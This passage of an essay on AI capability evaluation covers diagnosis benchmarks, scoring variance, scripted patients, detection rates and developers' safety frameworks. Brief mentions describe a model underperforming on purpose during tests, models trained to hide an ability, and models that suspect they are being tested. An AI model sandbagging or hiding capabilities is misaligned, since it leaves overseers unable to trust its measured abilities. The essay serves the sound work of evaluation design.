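The ceiling, in the bottom row, is the hardest to fill in. The model in the example gets 84% of the ceiling score from the complaint and 92% from the full record, a much smaller difference than the one between its raw scores. If testers generate patients from known probabilities, they can calculate the ceiling exactly, but the result applies only to patients like the generated ones. For real patients, they can ask a panel of doctors how likely each disease is at each stage. If the panel is well calibrated, the average probability it gives its leading diagnosis is an estimate of how often the panel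 would be right. A better diagnostician could be right more often, so this estimate is only a lower bound on the ceiling.

The panel also has to decide the correct answer separately for each version. Otherwise, the test will repeat a flaw in the symptom-only triage cases, which reused the answers from the fuller cases.

### Human scores, marks and wordings

Doctors should take the same test, but each doctor can see each patient only once, because a doctor who has seen the embolism patient's scan can't then diagnose her from the complaint alone. With two doctors for each of the six combinations, 100 patients require 1,200 readings, or 200 hours at ten minutes each. These readings are probably the design's largest cost.

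Disagreement among doctors limits how strict the marking can reasonably be. In ER-Reason, Mehandru and colleagues dealt with this by penalising ratings according to their distance from the physicians' rating. On the scale from −2 to +2, the penalty for rating a finding $j$ when the physicians rated it $i$ is proportional to

$$\frac{|i-j|}{4}$$

so a model that answers +1 instead of +2 loses a quarter as much as one that answers −2. Two physicians chose the same point only about half the time, but their final rankings of the diseases had a correlation of 0.766. Exact agreement alone would have made them look much further apart than they were.

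Strict and partial marks come from the same responses, so publishing both takes almost no extra work. It would also help to report the number of dangerous omissions, such as lists that leave out the embolism, because neither kind of mark distinguishes them from other errors.

Several wordings are worth more than many repetitions of one. If $n$ cases each appear in $w$ wordings with $r$ runs per wording, the variance of the average score is roughly

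$$\frac{\sigma_c^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{w}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{n\,w\,r}$$

where $\sigma_c$ is the spread in difficulty between cases, $\sigma_w$ the spread between wordings and $\sigma_e$ the remaining randomness. Suppose these are 40, 4 and 20 points. With 100 cases, one wording and one run, the standard error is 6.0 points. Ten runs of that wording reduce it only to 5.7. Four wordings with one run each reduce it to 4.6 with fewer than half as many responses.

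Testers can estimate such spreads from their own results. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), writing for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describe statistical models that divide the variation in benchmark scores among its sources. NIST applied this method to 22 leading language models on three benchmarks and reports that the method often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

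With four wordings and three runs, the full design produces 7,200 responses per model. That is affordable when each response is a paragraph, but not when each is a long attack on a simulated network. Testers can save money by testing each case with a random subset of the wordings.

### Letting the model ask

In the triage replication, models often asked the patient questions but never got a reply. A later version of the paper, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), calls for a test in which the model can ask questions and the patient's answers follow a fixed script. It describes this as "the most important missing experiment in this literature". Leaving questions unanswered may also affect models unequally, since Gemini 3 Flash asked a question in 52% of its prose answers and Claude Opus in only 17%.

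For the embolism case, doctors would write answers to the questions that a model might reasonably ask, such as that the left calf has been swollen since yesterday, that there is no fever, and that the flight took eleven hours. A program would match each question to one of these answers. If none fit, it would reply that the patient doesn't know. Every model would then get the same answer to the same question, which a language model playing the patient can't guarantee.

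To find out why a model does worse when it has to ask, the tester can start a fresh conversation and give the model, in one message, only the facts it obtained by asking. Let $F_{\text{all}}$ be its score with every fact in one message, $F_{\text{got}}$ its score with the obtained facts in one message, and $V$ its score in the original conversation. Then

$$F_{\text{all}}-V=(F_{\text{all}}-F_{\text{got}})+(F_{\text{got}}-V)$$

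If the three scores are 90%, 70% and 62%, the model loses 20 points because it didn't obtain some of the facts and 8 because of the conversation itself. Better questions are the remedy for the first loss, and a summary before the final answer might reduce the second.

Scripts take a lot of work. Fifty answers for each of 100 patients is 5,000 entries, and somebody has to check that the program matched the model's questions to the right answers. A scripted patient also never misunderstands a question or ignores good advice, so the test measures how well the model asks questions. Finding out how well the public would do with the model still requires a trial with people.

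### What benchmark builders do now

Few published benchmarks include even the easy parts of this design. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 32.4% included a human baseline. Evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure was available for 53.4%, and 40.7% used exact matching as their only scoring method.

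The reviewers recommend that when a benchmark requires a difficult output format, its makers separately test whether the model can produce it and let the model try again after a formatting mistake. They also recommend varying the wording and checking whether failures come from a lack of the ability being measured or from something else. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from a mathematics competition that bans calculators. The questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so success on them doesn't predict success with larger numbers.

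The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. The review also covers only conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out tests that companies publish themselves, including many tests of dangerous capabilities.

*Measuring what Matters* also recommends comparing a benchmark with others that measure similar abilities. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), tests of one ability should correlate with each other, and the correlations should distinguish that ability from others. Suppose that, across 20 models, diagnosis scores on patient records correlate at 0.8 with diagnosis scores in conversations. This would suggest a shared diagnostic ability, unless both also correlate at 0.8 with scores in school mathematics, in which case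 the result may show only that some models are more capable in general.

### What success and failure can show

A failed test doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability, but a failure means more when the conditions were favourable:

| | Model fails | Model succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable conditions | Good evidence that it isn't dangerous | Unclear, because the help may have made the difference |
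| Realistic conditions | Unclear, because an attacker might get more out of it | Good evidence that it is dangerous |

Success under realistic conditions can support a claim that a model is dangerous, but a claim that it is not dangerous needs a low score under favourable conditions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and whether they chose those scores before the test.

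In one example, novices score 60% on multiple-choice questions about laboratory problems. The developer decides in advance that a lower score from the model would be strong evidence against expert-level ability, because the questions are probably much easier than helping in a real laboratory. A higher score would be only weak evidence for that ability and would lead to further testing.

McCaslin and colleagues also ask for results under alternative conditions, because testers can't assume they know which conditions are favourable. Asking for a letter lowered scores in one part of the triage replication and raised them in another. More reasoning may not always help either. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave two Claude models a long triage instruction, both scored slightly lower with extended thinking than without it, although each result comes from a single run.

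A crossed design shows which combination suits each model best, but the highest of many scores tends to overstate a model's ability. If a model's true score is 60% under each of 24 combinations, and each measurement has an independent error of about 5 points, the highest score will be around 70%. This bias errs on the side of caution when a tester is trying to rule out a danger, but it can also lead a tester to claim wrongly that a model is dangerous.

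The usual remedy is to choose the conditions on some cases and measure the final score on others. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the US, the UK and the EU, suggests a first trial on two to five cases, tuning on 70–80% and keeping 20–30% for the final score (*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026). With 100 cases, that leaves about 25 for the final score, and a score of 60% would have a margin of error of about 19 points either way. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of cases usually matters more.

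### How good the test has to be

Suppose that releasing a dangerous model costs 20 times as much as restricting a safe one. If the probability that a model is dangerous is $p$, releasing it has an expected cost of $20p$ and restricting it has an expected cost of $1-p$. Release makes sense only when

$$20p<1-p,\quad\text{that is, when } p<\tfrac{1}{21}\approx 4.8\%$$

Now suppose 30% of models like this one are dangerous, and the test wrongly flags 5% of safe models. Of 1,000 such models, 300 are dangerous and 700 are safe. The table compares a test that detects 60% of the dangerous models with one that detects 95%.

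| | Detects 60% | Detects 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that pass | 120 | 15 |
| Safe models that pass | 665 | 665 |
| Chance that a passing model is dangerous | 15% | 2% |
| Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | 84% | 89% |

Only the test that detects 95% of dangerous models can justify a release. A model that passes the other test still has a 15% chance of being dangerous, three times the limit. A flagged model is nearly as likely to be dangerous under one test as under the other, so poor elicitation is mostly a problem when a model passes. To bring the risk after a pass below 4.8%, a test with this false-alarm rate has to detect at least 89% of dangerous models.

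The required detection rate depends on how likely the model was to be dangerous before testing. If only 10% of such models were dangerous, a model that passed the 60% test would have a 4.5% chance of being dangerous, just inside the limit. A test that was good enough for a weaker generation of models may therefore be inadequate for the next one.

A developer can make up for weak tests by running several if the tests are independent. If each test independently detects 60% of dangerous models, the risk that a model is dangerous is 7% after it passes two tests and 3% after it passes three. Three question sets that use the same poor prompt are not independent, because a model that fails to show its ability on one will probably fail to show it on the others for the same reason.

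The detection rate is also hard to know. One way to estimate it is to train some models to hide an ability and then ask a separate team to identify which models have it. This would measure how well the team elicits abilities that training has hidden, but the team might do better or worse with abilities that are hard to elicit for other reasons.

### Elicitation and safety margins in practice

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to approximating everything its assumed attacker could get a model to do. OpenAI tests with the most capable settings, the best available supporting software and a version of the model that almost never refuses. If it plans to release a model's weights, its tests should include further training, since anyone could then train the model themselves. It treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model might do later. If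 a model might be underperforming on purpose, the framework suggests finding a way to overcome this or using a conservative upper bound.

The framework does not quantify the safety margin. It says that OpenAI sets warning scores in advance for its automated tests, but it doesn't give those scores. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also notes that the framework doesn't discuss the details of the tests.

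In August 2026, OpenAI applied a rule-out standard to its upcoming model Astra. After several days of internal tests, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". Under the 2025 framework, a model with critical cyber capabilities could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI didn't have to show that Astra could do this before treating the possibility as serious.

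Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required it to spend 1% of compute on elicitation and keep a sixfold buffer between its models and the threshold for dangerous capabilities. It dropped both requirements in October 2024 because, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), specific methods can become outdated and the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. Anthropic replaced them with requirements to match the effort it expected from attackers and to estimate informally how further research would improve the model.

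Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) put the burden of proof on the company, which would treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently below it. The policy also set a qualitative safety margin by requiring that a model that went through the full assessment be unlikely to reach the threshold without surprising advances in widely accessible ways of improving it, such as better tools.

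The 2026 policy relies on argument, with Anthropic publishing a report every three to six months that analyses the risks of its models and explains whether the benefits justify them. Anthropic recommends that every leading developer make a strong argument that its models won't significantly raise the chance of catastrophe, but says it can't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations on its own. The policy requires outside review when a report covers a highly capable model and omits information that readers would need to judge the risk. A trust that helps oversee the company can also request a review.

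Giving up the sixfold buffer was reasonable if nobody knew how much protection it provided, but outsiders can check a number more easily than an argument. The choice also has consequences beyond one company. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

Developers could instead base the margin on measurements. If better prompts and tools raised the scores of earlier models by 10 to 15 points in the six months after release, a developer could add 15 points to a new model's score before comparing it with the threshold. The right margin would differ between tests and need regular updates. More reasoning alone raised GPT-5's CyberGym score by 14 points, so a margin of a few points could be far too small.

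Official evaluators give more detail about running tests than about acting on the results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that elicitation should suit the purpose of the evaluation, which doesn't always mean finding the most a model can do. It recommends recording every setting that testers tried, whether safeguards were on, and any signs that the model suspected a test. Its guidance builds on a US draft that NIST opened for comment in January 2026 through *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The network's guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results, so a developer could follow all of it and still have to decide alone how low a score must be to treat a capability as not dangerous.

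### Whether best-case testing overstates the risk

Critics can object that a test under ideal conditions will flag models that pose little danger in practice. The laboratory trial offers some support, since its models did well on expert virology questions but did not significantly help novices complete the core tasks. Unnecessary restrictions also do harm, for instance by keeping a useful model from biologists or people who repair software flaws. Anthropic said it abandoned tests fixed in advance partly because they could be "overly conservative" and could also miss new risks.

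Suppose more thorough elicitation raises the detection rate to 95% but also makes the test flag 40% of safe models. Restricting a safe model causes a loss of 1 unit, and missing a dangerous one causes a loss of either 20 units or 2. The table gives the total loss in each case for the same 1,000 models.

| Policy | Dangerous models released | Safe models restricted | Cost if a miss costs 20 | Cost if a miss costs 2 |
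|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 300 | 0 | 6,000 | 600 |
| Restrict everything | 0 | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| Test detects 60%, flags 5% of safe models | 120 | 35 | 2,435 | 275 |
| Test detects 95%, flags 40% of safe models | 15 | 280 | 580 | 310 |

When a miss has a weight of 20, the thorough test is the best of these policies despite its 280 false alarms, and the weaker test is worse than restricting every model without testing. The thorough test would be worth using until it flagged 57% of safe models. When a miss has a weight of only 2, the weaker test is slightly better, as the critics argue. The disagreement is therefore partly about how bad the worst outcomes are, which better test design can't settle.

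A flag also need not be the final decision. In the example from *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a high score leads to further tests, and OpenAI can order what it calls deep dives, which include laboratory studies and work with outside experts. These can show that the first test gave the model unrealistic help.

The follow-up has to be very sensitive, though. About half of the models that the thorough test flags are dangerous (285 of 565), so the starting risk rises from 30% to 50%. If the second test wrongly flags 10% of safe models, it has to detect about 96% of dangerous ones before a pass brings the risk below 4.8%. A small trial with novices is unlikely to be that sensitive. Even the laboratory trial could easily have missed a doubling of the odds of success, so a similar null result could not clear a flagged model under these assumptions.

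Developers can also reduce the cost of false alarms by choosing milder restrictions. If filters on dangerous topics cost a fifth as much as withholding a model and prevented the same harm, the ratio of costs would rise from 20 to 100, and filters would be worthwhile at any probability of danger above 1%. Real filters prevent only some of the harm, so the actual threshold would be higher. But a developer can reasonably add filters on evidence too weak to justify withholding the model.

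The critics' objection is strongest when testers supply help that no attacker would have. Giving a model the solution, for example, would raise its score without showing anything about misuse. Favourable conditions should therefore be the best that a capable attacker could plausibly arrange. These include the public fix if the attacker is exploiting published software flaws, and further training if the attacker has the model's weights.
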